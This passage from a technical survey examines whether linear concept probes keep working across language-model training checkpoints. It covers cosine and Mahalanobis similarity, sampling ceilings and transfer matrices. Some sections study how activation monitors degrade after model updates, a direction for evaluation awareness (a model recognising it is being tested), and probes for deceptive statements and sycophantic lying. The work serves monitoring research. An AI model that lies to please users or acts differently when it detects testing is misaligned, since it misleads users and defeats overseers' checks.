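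Most of that fall came from the scale of the activations. In the two-class example above, noise with standard deviation σ reduces accuracy to Φ(2/√(1 + σ²)), which falls to 60% at σ ≈ 7.8. If training halves every activation, a refitted probe is still 97.7% accurate, but the critical noise also halves, to 3.9. The paper corrects for this by rescaling each layer's activations to the same typical size at every checkpoint. After the correction, the critical noise was nearly flat, with values of 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. The paper treats scale as a problem only for comparisons between layers, but the flat curve suggests it also distorts comparisons between checkpoints.

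A smaller effect remained after the correction. Starting from the checkpoint at step 1,000, the same study fine-tuned the model on moral stories, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text with no moral theme. The probe's best accuracy was 74% to 75% in all three cases. The encoding was most fragile after the repeated statements, even at matched scale, though the 95% interval for the difference from the stories barely excluded zero.

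Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, also looked for changes that probe accuracy doesn't show. For 12 linguistic concepts and 19 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-410M and 1B, they measured how strongly the gradient of the training loss aligned with the directions a probe used, and compared this with the alignment for a control probe trained on random labels. In about 45% of the layer-by-layer curves, the alignment peaked more than once, and some of these fluctuations continued after decodability had stabilised. This suggests that a flat probe score can coincide with renewed training pressure on the same directions, although, as they note, alignment with the loss does not show that the model uses the concept.

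The fragility study also changed the test sentences, which gave clearer evidence of learning than the noise did. In its harder pairs, the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to one's parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. The pairs fall into four types of construction that share almost no contrasting words. A probe fitted on three types and tested on the fourth scored 55% at initialisation, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% from step 9,000. A classifier that used only individual words scored about 60% on the same test. So the model acquired something during early pretraining that carries over to new wording.

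### A concept that becomes readable during pretraining

Word cues also help little in the binding task from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Binding means keeping track of which item in a prompt goes with which name. Each prompt lists six names, each with a one-word task, followed by some distracting tokens and a query for one name's task. The experimenters draw new pairings for every prompt, so a name alone gives no information about its task. The probe has to identify the right task from the activation at the last token.

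Blind guessing among the 25 possible tasks is right 4% of the time. A probe that detects only which six tasks appear in the prompt, without linking any of them to a name, can reach 16.7% by guessing among those six. The paper uses 16.7% as its main baseline.

The table shows how the accuracy of refitted probes at a fixed middle layer changed during pretraining. The rank correlation is 1 if accuracy rises at every checkpoint.

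| Pythia model | Checkpoints | Rank correlation of accuracy with training step | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 9 | −0.24 (not significant) | near or below the baseline |
| 410M | 10 | +0.47 (not significant) | near or below the baseline |
| 1B | 14 | +0.89 | 65–71% |
| 1.4B | 7 | +1.00 | 65–71% |
| 6.9B | 7 | +0.96 | 65–71% |

In the three larger models, training made the binding readable. Probes failed on the same task in the smaller models, which had the same architecture and training data. This is evidence that access to the words in the prompts is not enough for a probe to find the answer. The smaller models may still contain information about the binding, since the probe read only one layer and could use only a linear rule.

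The exact accuracies depend on the set-up. In a second implementation for the 1.4B model, accuracy rose from 26% to 97%. This implementation shared no analysis code with the first, and its read layer was chosen on separate data. Accuracy was already above the baseline at the first checkpoint tested, so this run cannot show when the binding first became readable. The study also reports a similar rise for OLMo 2 1B and 13B, but its release omits the code that produced those probes, so others cannot check them.

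### Controls for a decodability claim

Showing that training made a concept readable requires a comparison with an untrained model. Pythia and OLMo both provide a checkpoint from initialisation, so the comparison takes little extra work, though researchers should tune the probe's penalty separately for each checkpoint. A rise above the untrained score is not sufficient evidence, because training can also make individual words easier to read. The probe for single morally loaded words scored 59% at initialisation and later reached 95%, but a classifier given only the words scored 86%.

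Reworded and out-of-distribution tests address that possibility. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on the finished Llama 3.1 8B model predicted which capabilities a query required. They were right on 94% of ordinary queries, against 83% for a word-count classifier. On queries with deliberately misleading wording, the probes' accuracy fell to 60% and the classifier's to 39%. The probes' lead grew from 11 to 21 points, which is good evidence that they used more than the words. Rewording must change positive and negative examples in the same way, or it can introduce a new cue, as it did in the OLMo 3 study.

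Researchers should also report how well a trivial method scores. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues trained a probe on Pythia-410M to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and it scored 93% after about 1,000 steps. That is 26 percentage points better than always guessing the more common answer, which scores 67%, but only 8 points better than a classifier that sees only the last word before the verb, which scores 85%.

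For their main experiments, they used a control task that gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe that memorises words can do well on this control, so they subtracted the control score from the score on the real task. Maruyama and Pace instead assigned random labels to whole prompts and repeated the test 20 times. The average AUC was 0.51, but individual runs varied widely at later checkpoints. A single run with random labels is a poor control because a random split usually puts slightly more harmful prompts in one group. When the real classes are far apart, even a small imbalance can tilt the direction towards or away from harm.

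*Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies such baselines throughout training. It tests whether probes can separate 35 categories of words in the matrix that converts Pythia-160M's final activations into token scores. A category counts as decodable only once its accuracy has been at least 55%, and at least 5 points above its value at initialisation, for three checkpoints in a row. The median accuracy starts close to the scores for shuffled labels and matched random categories. By the end of pretraining, it is 27 points above the 95th percentile of those controls.

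Whether a probe appears to succeed can depend on the baseline. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* also tested whether probes on four finished code models could read a variable's final value in a program. On three of the models, accuracy was 2.8 to 3.7 times the rate for guessing among all possible values, but only 0.9 to 1.2 times the rate for guessing among the values already visible in the prompt. None of the four models was clearly above this second baseline.

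## Comparing weight vectors between checkpoints

Refitting a probe at every checkpoint produces a series of weight vectors. Many researchers compare these vectors directly, instead of testing one checkpoint's probe on another's activations. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁·w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖),

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores the lengths of the vectors and the offsets of the probes, so it cannot reveal that a threshold has stopped working. Two random vectors in d dimensions have a cosine close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for a width of 4,096. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, but it still corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees.

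The angle between two probes' weight vectors does not show whether either probe could replace the other, because it does not depend on how the activations vary. For example, if activations have two coordinates and the second is always zero, the weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) give every input the same score, even though they are 79 degrees apart.

A small angle can be just as misleading. Suppose the class means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with independent noise of variance one on each coordinate. The best weights are proportional to (1, 0.1), and the probe is 84% accurate. Training then removes the class difference on the second coordinate and raises the standard deviation there to 50. The refitted weights are (1, 0), only 6 degrees away, and the refitted probe is still 84% accurate. The frozen probe drops to 58%, because its weight of 0.1 on the second coordinate adds noise with a standard deviation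 of 5 to its output. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* notes that real residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values.

### Sampling noise and the ceiling

Probes fitted on different samples from the same checkpoint have slightly different directions, so a cosine below 1 between two checkpoints does not by itself show that the model's representation has changed. The cosine between probes fitted on separate samples at one checkpoint provides a ceiling, the highest value to expect when comparing checkpoints with fresh samples. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a ceiling within a single model. It measures the cosine between a direction for the penalty on false negatives and one for the penalty on false positives, then compares it with the cosine between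 two estimates of each direction, made from separate halves of the patients.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for the ceiling of a mean-difference direction. Suppose that there are n examples per class, the class means are a distance δ apart, and each of the d coordinates has independent noise with standard deviation σ. Splitting the sample in half gives two estimates of the direction. Each equals the true difference plus noise with variance 4σ²/n per coordinate. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so the expected dot product of the estimates is δ², while the expected squared length of each is δ² + 4dσ²/n. Dividing the first by the second gives

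expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ.

The ceiling can be very low. In the earlier rotation example, the class means were 4 standard deviations apart. With 4,096 dimensions and 500 examples per class, κ is 1.95 and the ceiling is 0.33, an angle of 71 degrees. Probes trained on the two halves of the data from the same checkpoint can therefore look almost unrelated, even though each is about 87% accurate.

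The ceiling may be much higher on real activations. Varshney used 256 harmful and 256 ordinary prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found values of ρ between 33 and 61 at six layers. Directions computed from separate halves of the prompts had cosines of 0.979 to 0.994, within 0.001 of the formula's predictions, so sampling noise accounted for only 6 to 12 degrees of angle between them. Harmful and ordinary prompts are easy to tell apart, and a subtler concept would probably have a lower ceiling. More data also helps when the directions come from classifiers. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) finds that the variance of directions separating examples of a concept from random examples is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples.

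Even a cosine very close to 1 is hard to interpret without the sample size. Chhabra and Khalili reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of a language model and a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits, but they did not report how many prompts they used. Varshney estimates that the ceiling could be between 0.958 and 0.998, depending on the number of prompts and on how class separation grows with model width.

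The ceiling should be measured in the later model as well as the earlier one, because an update can make the activations noisier without rotating the direction. When Varshney quantized the Qwen model to 4 bits, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original, while the ceiling within the 4-bit model was 0.980. The gap was more than twice the ceiling's standard deviation across random splits, which is good evidence that the direction rotated slightly.

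At 8 bits the cosine was 0.9999, well above the split-half ceiling of 0.983, because both directions came from the same prompts and shared most of their sampling error. With shared prompts, an unchanged direction has a cosine close to 1, so a small rotation can lower the cosine without bringing it below the ceiling, and go undetected. Using different prompts at the two checkpoints avoids this problem. For mean-difference directions, the expected cosine is then approximately the true cosine multiplied by √(c₁c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the ceilings at the two checkpoints for samples of that size. If the measured cosine is 0.60 and both ceilings are 0.80, the estimated true cosine is 0.75, which corresponds to a rotation of 41 degrees instead of the 53 degrees calculated from the measured cosine.

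### Penalties and units

The penalty in a logistic regression can also make a direction appear to rotate. If training halves every activation, a probe needs weights twice as large to produce the same scores. The same penalty then has a stronger effect and pulls the refitted weights towards the mean-difference direction. In the earlier example with unequal noise on two coordinates, that direction was 31 degrees from the best linear classifier, so a change of scale alone could rotate the weights by much of that angle. The ceiling would not reveal this effect, because both of its probes are fitted to activations of the same scale from one checkpoint. Repeating the comparison with several penalties would reveal it.

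The strength of the penalty can decide the result. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training separates sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user, from other kinds of falsehood. In three Llama models, the probe directions for the two were less similar after post-training. In two Qwen models, similarity fell only with a much stronger penalty.

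Many probes rescale each coordinate by its standard deviation, which differs between checkpoints, so their weights at two checkpoints are not in the same coordinate system. Using raw activations removes that mismatch but lets a few large coordinates dominate the comparison. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, raw cosines for one pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts the experiment held out. The study therefore divides both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before comparing mean-difference directions. Using each model's own standard deviations instead changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the chosen layers.

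### A classifier that turns while the class means stay still

Training can also change the noise around the class means. Suppose that the means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and that the noise has variance one on each coordinate and correlation r between them. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so it cannot separate them by itself. But when r is positive, it contains some of the same noise as the first coordinate, and a probe can subtract part of that noise. The best weights are

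w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) ∝ (1, −r),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise.

With r = 0, the best weights are (1, 0) and accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%. If training raises r to 0.8, the best weights turn by 39 degrees to (1, −0.8), and a refitted probe reaches Φ(1/0.6), or 95.2%. The frozen probe stays at 84.1% because it uses only the first coordinate, whose distribution has not changed. The transfer gap of 11 percentage points therefore comes entirely from the refitted probe's improvement, and the mean-difference direction has not moved.

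If training instead lowers r from 0.8 to 0, the two weight vectors are the same as before and still 39 degrees apart, but the frozen probe, with weights (1, −0.8), falls from 95.2% to 78.3%. A refitted probe scores 84.1%, so about 11 points of the loss come from the concept becoming harder to read and about 6 from using the old weights.

Classifiers trained on brain recordings also use correlated noise. In *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification*, classifiers gave slightly more weight to face-responsive voxels (small volumes of tissue in a brain scan) whose noise correlated with that of scene-responsive voxels. The effect was consistent across participants, but the average rank correlation was only 0.045.

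### Weighting the angle by the data

Ying and colleagues use a measure that takes the distribution of activations into account, which they call the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) √(w₂ᵀΣw₂)).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations, with both classes together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the expression is their correlation on the test data. Weights along a direction in which the activations never vary do not affect this correlation. For the probes (1, 0) and (1, 5) above, which always agree, the Mahalanobis cosine is 1, although the plain cosine is 0.20.

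Language models commonly have directions along which their activations barely vary. The test activations in this study have 8,192 coordinates but, by the study's estimate, vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. The data hardly constrain a probe's weights in the remaining dimensions, and random differences there can hide close agreement between two probes.

To test the Mahalanobis cosine, Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate true from false or honest from deceptive statements in several datasets, then tested each probe on the other datasets. The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in cross-dataset AUC, against 56% for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, both when the probe transferred almost perfectly (AUC 0.99) and when it transferred poorly (AUC 0.60). In simulations with five kinds of data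 distribution, the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 95% of the variance and the plain cosine between 1% and 55%.

The paper leaves a theoretical explanation to future work, but a simple case suggests part of it. If both classes have the same within-class covariance Σ and w₂ is the best linear classifier, the Mahalanobis cosine equals the share of the available class separation that w₁ captures. In the correlated-noise example at r = 0.8, it is 0.6. The frozen probe therefore has 0.6 times the refitted probe's separation, which accounts for the entire gap between 84.1% and 95.2% accuracy. Using the covariance of both classes together gives 0.82 instead, because the difference between the classes then counts as variance on which the probes agree.

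This evidence comes from moving probes between datasets on a fixed model. The covariance also changes between checkpoints, so computing the Mahalanobis cosine requires activations from the checkpoint where the old probe will run. For example, the within-class Mahalanobis cosine of the same two weight vectors is 0.6 with the covariance at r = 0.8 and 0.78 with the covariance at r = 0. The calculation also requires a refitted probe, and therefore labels, but the same labels can be used to measure the frozen probe's AUC directly. This makes the Mahalanobis cosine more useful for explaining a transfer result than for replacing the AUC test.

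Low similarity between two vectors does not rule out a single vector that works for both, either. In the same experiments, probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored close to chance on sycophantic lying, with an AUC of about 0.55, but a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe.

### Base models and their successors

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* measures both the angle between probe weight vectors and how well the probes transfer between models. It examines two successors of each of four base models. One is a reasoning model distilled by supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples produced with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The other is the developer's own instruction-tuned model.

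The main test uses XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts with similar alarming words, such as questions about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. The experiment fits a coordinate rescaling and a logistic regression on each base model, then applies both unchanged to the successors. The test prompts are always of kinds absent from the probe's training data. The angles in the table are between mean-difference directions, not between the probes' weights.

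| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Base probe's AUC, before → after | Refitted probe's AUC | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 → 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 → 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.027 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 → 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 → 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.023 |
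| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 → 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 → 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 → 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 → 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.010 |

Despite these rotations, the frozen probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts from other sources. The angle predicted the transfer gap poorly. Of the two largest rotations, one had the smallest gap and the other had the largest. The gap was positive for every successor, but in five of the eight cases the frozen probe had improved, and the gap arose because a refitted probe improved more. This is similar to the correlated-noise example, although the results do not show whether correlated noise is the cause.

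The results do not prove that the probes work equally well on the successors. The 95% intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045 in AUC, and according to the paper, these intervals are too narrow because the training sets overlap.

Sampling noise explains little of the rotation, since a split-half correction changed the cosines for the distilled models by at most 0.03. Distillation also rotated 38 control directions by similar amounts, so the rotation is not specific to harmfulness. The study built these controls from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The direction for prompt length rotated more than the one for harmfulness in all four families.

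The frozen probes on the distilled models also kept 88% to 98% of the class separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the earlier formula for a pure rotation predicts from the angles. The instruction-tuned models showed no consistent difference. Part of the rotation in the distilled models may lie in directions that don't affect the probe's output, but the study treats this as exploratory.

The cosines between the weights of the base probe and those of the distilled model's own probe were lower, at 0.67 to 0.77, or about 40 to 48 degrees. The study did not measure how far apart two probes trained on the same model would be, which would have given a ceiling for comparison, so it treats these cosines as lower bounds on agreement.

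Probes may transfer less well for other concepts and updates. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, frozen probes lost a median of about 0.037 in AUC after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights. The loss was especially large for probes that detect personal information.

### Evaluation awareness in OLMo 3

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* follows a direction for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, through post-training. The study computes a mean-difference direction for each of the base, SFT, DPO and Think versions of OLMo 3, using last-token activations from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ only in whether they suggest a real user or an evaluator.

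At the best layer, the cosine between the base model's direction and the post-trained directions was 0.72 (44 degrees) in the 7B model and 0.83 (34 degrees) in the 32B model. The cosines among the SFT, DPO and Think versions were all at least 0.998 (less than 4 degrees), so most of the change occurred between the base model and the end of SFT. The AUC for separating benchmark prompts from ordinary user conversations also rose after SFT and then levelled off.

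The study reports no ceiling, which matters with only 16 pairs. All the versions received the same pairs, so their directions share much of the error from the choice of prompts. The cosine of 0.998 shows that DPO and the later reasoning training hardly changed the model's average response to the contrast in these prompts, but a different set of 16 pairs might still give a noticeably different direction on any one version. The lower cosines with the base model show a real change in the direction computed from these pairs, though some of the 34 to 44 degrees could come from prompt-specific effects that changed during SFT. Comparing the directions computed from two separate sets of eight pairs would give a rough ceiling for each version.

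The study also does not report how well the base direction works on the post-trained models. If a post-trained direction had an AUC of 0.90, the formula for a pure rotation would predict an AUC of 0.82 for a frozen base direction with a cosine of 0.72 to it. Such predictions can be unreliable, as the distilled models show, so measuring the actual loss in OLMo 3 would require testing the frozen direction.

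## Experiments with frozen and refitted probes

The angle between a concept's directions at two checkpoints does not reliably predict whether the old probe will work on the newer model. The direct test is to run the old probe on the newer model's activations and compare its score with a refitted probe's. The experiments below come from pretraining, continued training and post-training. Most cover only a few pairs of checkpoints, and some rely on angles or on tools other than concept probes.

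### The transfer matrix

A complete test covers every pair of checkpoints. The experimenter first splits the labelled prompts into a training set and a test set, and keeps the same split throughout. Otherwise a prompt could help to fit a probe at one checkpoint and then test it at the next, where its activation may be almost the same. The layer, the token position and the fitting method also stay fixed. The procedure then has four steps:

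1. Run all the prompts through every checkpoint and store the activations.
2. Fit one probe at each checkpoint i, using the training prompts.
3. Apply each probe unchanged to the test activations from every checkpoint j, and record its score A(i, j).
4. Fit a pooled probe on the training activations from all the checkpoints, and test it at each one.

The diagonal cells A(j, j) hold the refitted probes' scores, and each row follows one frozen probe. King and Dehaene's grid for brain recordings has the same layout, with moments in place of checkpoints. The transfer gap in cell (i, j) is A(j, j) − A(i, j). A frozen probe's total loss since its own checkpoint then splits into two parts:

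A(i, i) − A(i, j) = [A(i, i) − A(j, j)] + [A(j, j) − A(i, j)].

The first bracket is the decline in the refitted probes' scores, and the second is the transfer gap. An experimenter who tests only the frozen probe can measure the sum of the two but can't tell how much each contributes.

Most of the computing time goes into running the model. For a Pythia model with 154 checkpoints, the matrix has 23,716 cells but requires only 154 probe fits, plus one for the pooled probe. The activations of 2,000 prompts at one layer take up about 6 gigabytes across all 154 checkpoints, even at a width of 5,120.

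A small invented matrix shows how to read the results. The noise has variance one in every direction, and the two classes are equally common. At checkpoint 1, the class means lie at ±1 along some direction. By checkpoint 2, this direction has turned by 40 degrees and the means have moved out to ±2. By checkpoint 3, the direction has turned another 40 degrees in the same plane. The pooled probe uses the difference between the class means, computed over the activations from all the checkpoints.

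| Probe | Accuracy at checkpoint 1 | At checkpoint 2 | At checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted at 1 | 84.1% | 93.7% | 63.6% |
| Fitted at 2 | 77.8% | 97.7% | 93.7% |
| Fitted at 3 | 56.9% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| Pooled | 74.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% |

The first probe does better at checkpoint 2 than at its own checkpoint, because the classes have moved further apart, but it drops to 63.6% at checkpoint 3. Testing only the first pair would therefore make the direction look fairly stable. The matrix is also asymmetric. Moving a probe from checkpoint 1 to 2 leaves a gap of 4.0 percentage points, and moving one from 2 to 1 leaves a gap of 6.3 points. The angle between the two probes is the same in both cases, so the scores can't be worked out from the angles alone.

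The pooled probe nearly matches the refitted probe at checkpoint 2 but trails it by 9.5 points at checkpoint 1. The later checkpoints have larger class differences, so they have more influence on the pooled direction. A low pooled score at one checkpoint may therefore reflect this weighting, and another vector might score higher there.

If the probe rescales its inputs, the experimenter can keep the old means and standard deviations or recompute them on the new model. Keeping them tests the probe as it would run in a monitor. Recomputing them is a more lenient test of the weights alone, because it removes shifts and changes of scale in each coordinate. The experimenter also needs to know how much scores vary when the model has not changed, and can estimate this by fitting a second probe at the same checkpoint on different prompts.

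### Drift during pretraining

Maruyama and Pace made the broadest comparison across checkpoints of a large model, although they measured cosine similarities instead of transfer scores. They compared the mean-difference directions for general harmfulness in all 741 pairs of their 39 OLMo 3 7B checkpoints. Directions from nearby checkpoints were always more similar than directions from more distant ones, so the highest values in the similarity matrix form a band along the diagonal.

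The similarity fell unevenly, with the checkpoints forming three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and the SFT, DPO and Instruct models. Maruyama and Pace point out that uneven checkpoint spacing is unlikely to explain the boundaries within pretraining, because those boundaries fall inside evenly spaced groups. Spacing could otherwise create such blocks, since the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at first and 100,000 steps apart later.

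The largest single change came between the base model and SFT and persisted through DPO and into the final Instruct model. The researchers did not know how many training steps separated the base and SFT models, so the result doesn't show that the direction moved faster per step. The evaluation-awareness directions in OLMo 3 also changed mainly between the base model and the end of SFT.

The block pattern was nearly identical for every category of harm. The average activations of harmful and harmless prompts also shifted at the same points in training, sharply at the start and then in a few smaller bursts. This suggests that much of the shift affected the whole representation.

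Each category direction's similarity to the general direction changed little after the first few thousand steps. This is consistent with training rotating the whole space, which would preserve the angles between directions. During SFT, however, the privacy and hate-speech directions moved closer to the general one, so a shared rotation cannot explain all of the change at that stage.

The early part of the matrix is harder to interpret. Near initialisation, the probes could separate the original test prompts, probably by their words. If the direction changes later, the probe may have started to read something other than the words, or the same concept may have moved to a new direction. The cosine between an early and a late direction cannot be used to tell which happened.

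McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested a frozen reader across two distant pretraining checkpoints, but used a sparse autoencoder instead of a probe. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the activation from them. Its score is the explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation.

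The test used layer 3 of a Pythia-70M model at steps 3,000 and 143,000. The frozen autoencoder's explained variance was 0.907 at the checkpoint it was trained on and −0.86 at the other, meaning its squared error there was 1.86 times that of always predicting the average.

A concept probe has an easier job, because it needs only one score to rank the examples correctly. McCann also fitted the rotation R that best maps one checkpoint's activations onto the other's, and the size of this rotation gives a rough idea of how a concept probe might fare. The distance ‖R − I‖ was 16.81 in a space of 512 dimensions. For a rotation, the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is

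1 − ‖R − I‖² / (2 × 512) = 0.72,

or an angle of about 44 degrees. Under the earlier formula for a pure rotation, a probe with an AUC of 0.95 would still reach about 0.88 after a turn of that size.

A concept probe could therefore still work fairly well even though the autoencoder collapsed. The estimate is an average over all directions, so the direction of a particular concept may have turned much more or much less. Training also did more than rotate the space, since the autoencoder explained only 0.73 of the variance after McCann corrected for the rotation.

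The amount of training between checkpoints probably matters too. McCann trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of brackets, and an autoencoder transferred between its checkpoints at steps 30,000 and 58,000 still explained 90% to 95% of the variance. But that model is much smaller than Pythia-70M and its task is much simpler, so we can't isolate the effect of the training interval by comparing the two.

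In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reports that readers failed faster. Readers matched to one checkpoint fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three random seeds. These experiments appear to use small transformers with eight layers and a width of 256. The training stories are made by filling template slots, such as a name, a place and an object, so the correct label is always known.

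It is unclear what kind of reader failed. Dingeto calls them probes in the main text, where "probe" means a linear decoder, but readers in the appendix. Elsewhere, Dingeto uses "reader" for larger networks that turn activations into text. A map fitted between the two checkpoints' activations restored the readers' performance, so the information survived. If they were linear probes, this would be a clear case of a concept that stayed decodable while the probes' old weights stopped working.

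The figure of 1,500 steps does not apply to large models. Some training runs in this setting last only 3,000 steps, whereas 1,500 steps is about 1% of a Pythia run. Small models trained on a few story templates may also reorganise their activations more freely than a model trained on varied text.

These results give little evidence about how long a frozen concept probe keeps working during the pretraining of a large model. The OLMo 3 matrix measures angles, the Pythia test covers one pair of checkpoints with a different kind of reader, and the fast decay comes from toy models. A transfer matrix for a well-controlled concept, such as the truth of statements with matched vocabulary, would be much more informative.

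### When the refitted probe declines too

A frozen probe can also fail because the concept has become harder to read. Dingeto produced a clear drop in readability while continuing to train Pythia-160M. The experiment added small linear classifiers, or heads, to detect which of 64 common content words had appeared in the recent text. The heads' errors counted towards the model's training loss, which pushed the model to keep those words easy to read at one layer.

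Dingeto then removed the heads and trained the model for 2,000 more steps on ordinary next-token prediction, using 131 million tokens of web text. At each test, Dingeto fitted new probes to detect the words. As a control, an ordinary model without heads went through the same training. The table gives the average AUC for two groups of words.

| Further training steps | Model previously trained with heads | Control model |
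|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 and 0.992 | 0.768 and 0.796 |
| 250 | 0.827 and 0.849 | 0.769 and 0.795 |
| 1,000 | 0.806 and 0.823 | 0.771 and 0.795 |
| 2,000 | 0.789 and 0.812 | 0.770 and 0.793 |

Most of the extra readability disappeared within 250 steps. The probes were new each time, so outdated probe weights cannot explain the decline. The change of text did not cause it either, because the AUC fell just as far when the model trained on unseen text from its original source. Using the heads at every tenth step slowed the decline, and the AUCs were 0.849 and 0.900 after 2,000 steps.

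These words were unusually readable only because of the heads, and the result comes from a single seed. Concepts that help with next-token prediction may stay readable longer.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* reports both a decline in the refitted probe's performance and a transfer gap in its reinforcement-learning experiment. The experiment uses the version of OLMo 3 7B trained with reinforcement learning on code directly from the base model. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score better than the rest of their group. As in the earlier binding task, the probe must identify which task belongs to a given name in the prompt.

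The experimenters fitted one probe on the base model and kept it unchanged, and they fitted another at each later checkpoint.

| Probe | Accuracy on the base model | Accuracy at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.864 | 0.714 | −0.150 |
| Refitted | 0.864 | 0.792 | −0.072 |

The final transfer gap is 0.078, so refitting recovers slightly more than half of the frozen probe's loss. The rest also appears in the refitted probe. The paper warns against treating the recovered part as a measure of rotation and the remaining part as a measure of lost information. A gap can arise without any rotation, and a refitted linear probe can perform worse because the information has moved into a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

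Changes in offsets may also contribute to the gap. This probe chooses among 25 tasks by computing a separate score for each and taking the highest. If training raises the scores for some tasks and lowers them for others, the probe will make more mistakes even if each weight vector still ranks its own examples well. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these score shifts from a change in the directions.

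The required accuracy determines whether the result is evidence against the same direction reading the concept throughout training. If the requirement is 70%, the frozen probe still passes at the end of training. At 75%, only the refitted probe passes, so the concept is decodable but the old weights no longer read it accurately enough. At 80%, both probes fail. At any of these thresholds, a different set of weights might work throughout training, but only a pooled probe or a similar search could find it.

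It is less certain that the refitted probe's accuracy declines. It fell with training in this comparison (rank correlation −0.893, p = 0.012), but another analysis of the same training run found no trend in a refitted probe. The p-values in the first comparison are consistent with seven checkpoints, while the second analysis lists five. With five checkpoints, even a rank correlation of −0.9 gives a p-value of 0.083, so the second analysis could easily have missed a real decline.

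The frozen probe's accuracy declined more consistently, falling at every checkpoint. However, this result comes from one model and one training run, and the public files do not yet include everything needed to reproduce the post-training results. Other kinds of post-training can have the opposite effect on readability. In the same study, probe accuracy on the binding task in OLMo 2 7B rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off.

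### How post-training affects different layers and positions

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, also studied GRPO, but compared directions instead of moving a probe. The concept was whether a question calls for reasoning or for recalling a fact. The dataset had 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length. Nabi collected last-token activations from Qwen3-0.6B and from a public version of it trained with GRPO on mathematics.

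The best refitted probes had an AUC of 1.00 on both models, but the average cosine between the two models' mean-difference directions was only 0.453 across the 28 layers, an angle of 63 degrees. The average was almost the same, 0.445, for the weights of logistic-regression probes. The directions were close in the first layers, fell to a cosine of about 0.17 near layer 15, and became somewhat more similar again towards the last layers.

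Sampling noise is unlikely to explain such low cosines between mean-difference directions, because both models received the same questions. However, the old direction could still separate the classes well despite a low cosine. Nabi reports a refitted accuracy of 99.75% for the best base-model layer, which corresponds to a class separation of about 5.6 standard deviations in the simple two-class example. If training only rotated the direction, a frozen probe would still have an AUC of about 0.96 at a cosine of 0.453 and about 0.75 at a cosine of 0.173.

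These predictions come from a simplified model, and the real activations may behave differently. Still, they show that Nabi's result is compatible with a wide range of outcomes for the old probe. The result supports the claim that the refitted direction changed, but it does not establish whether one vector could read the distinction in both models.

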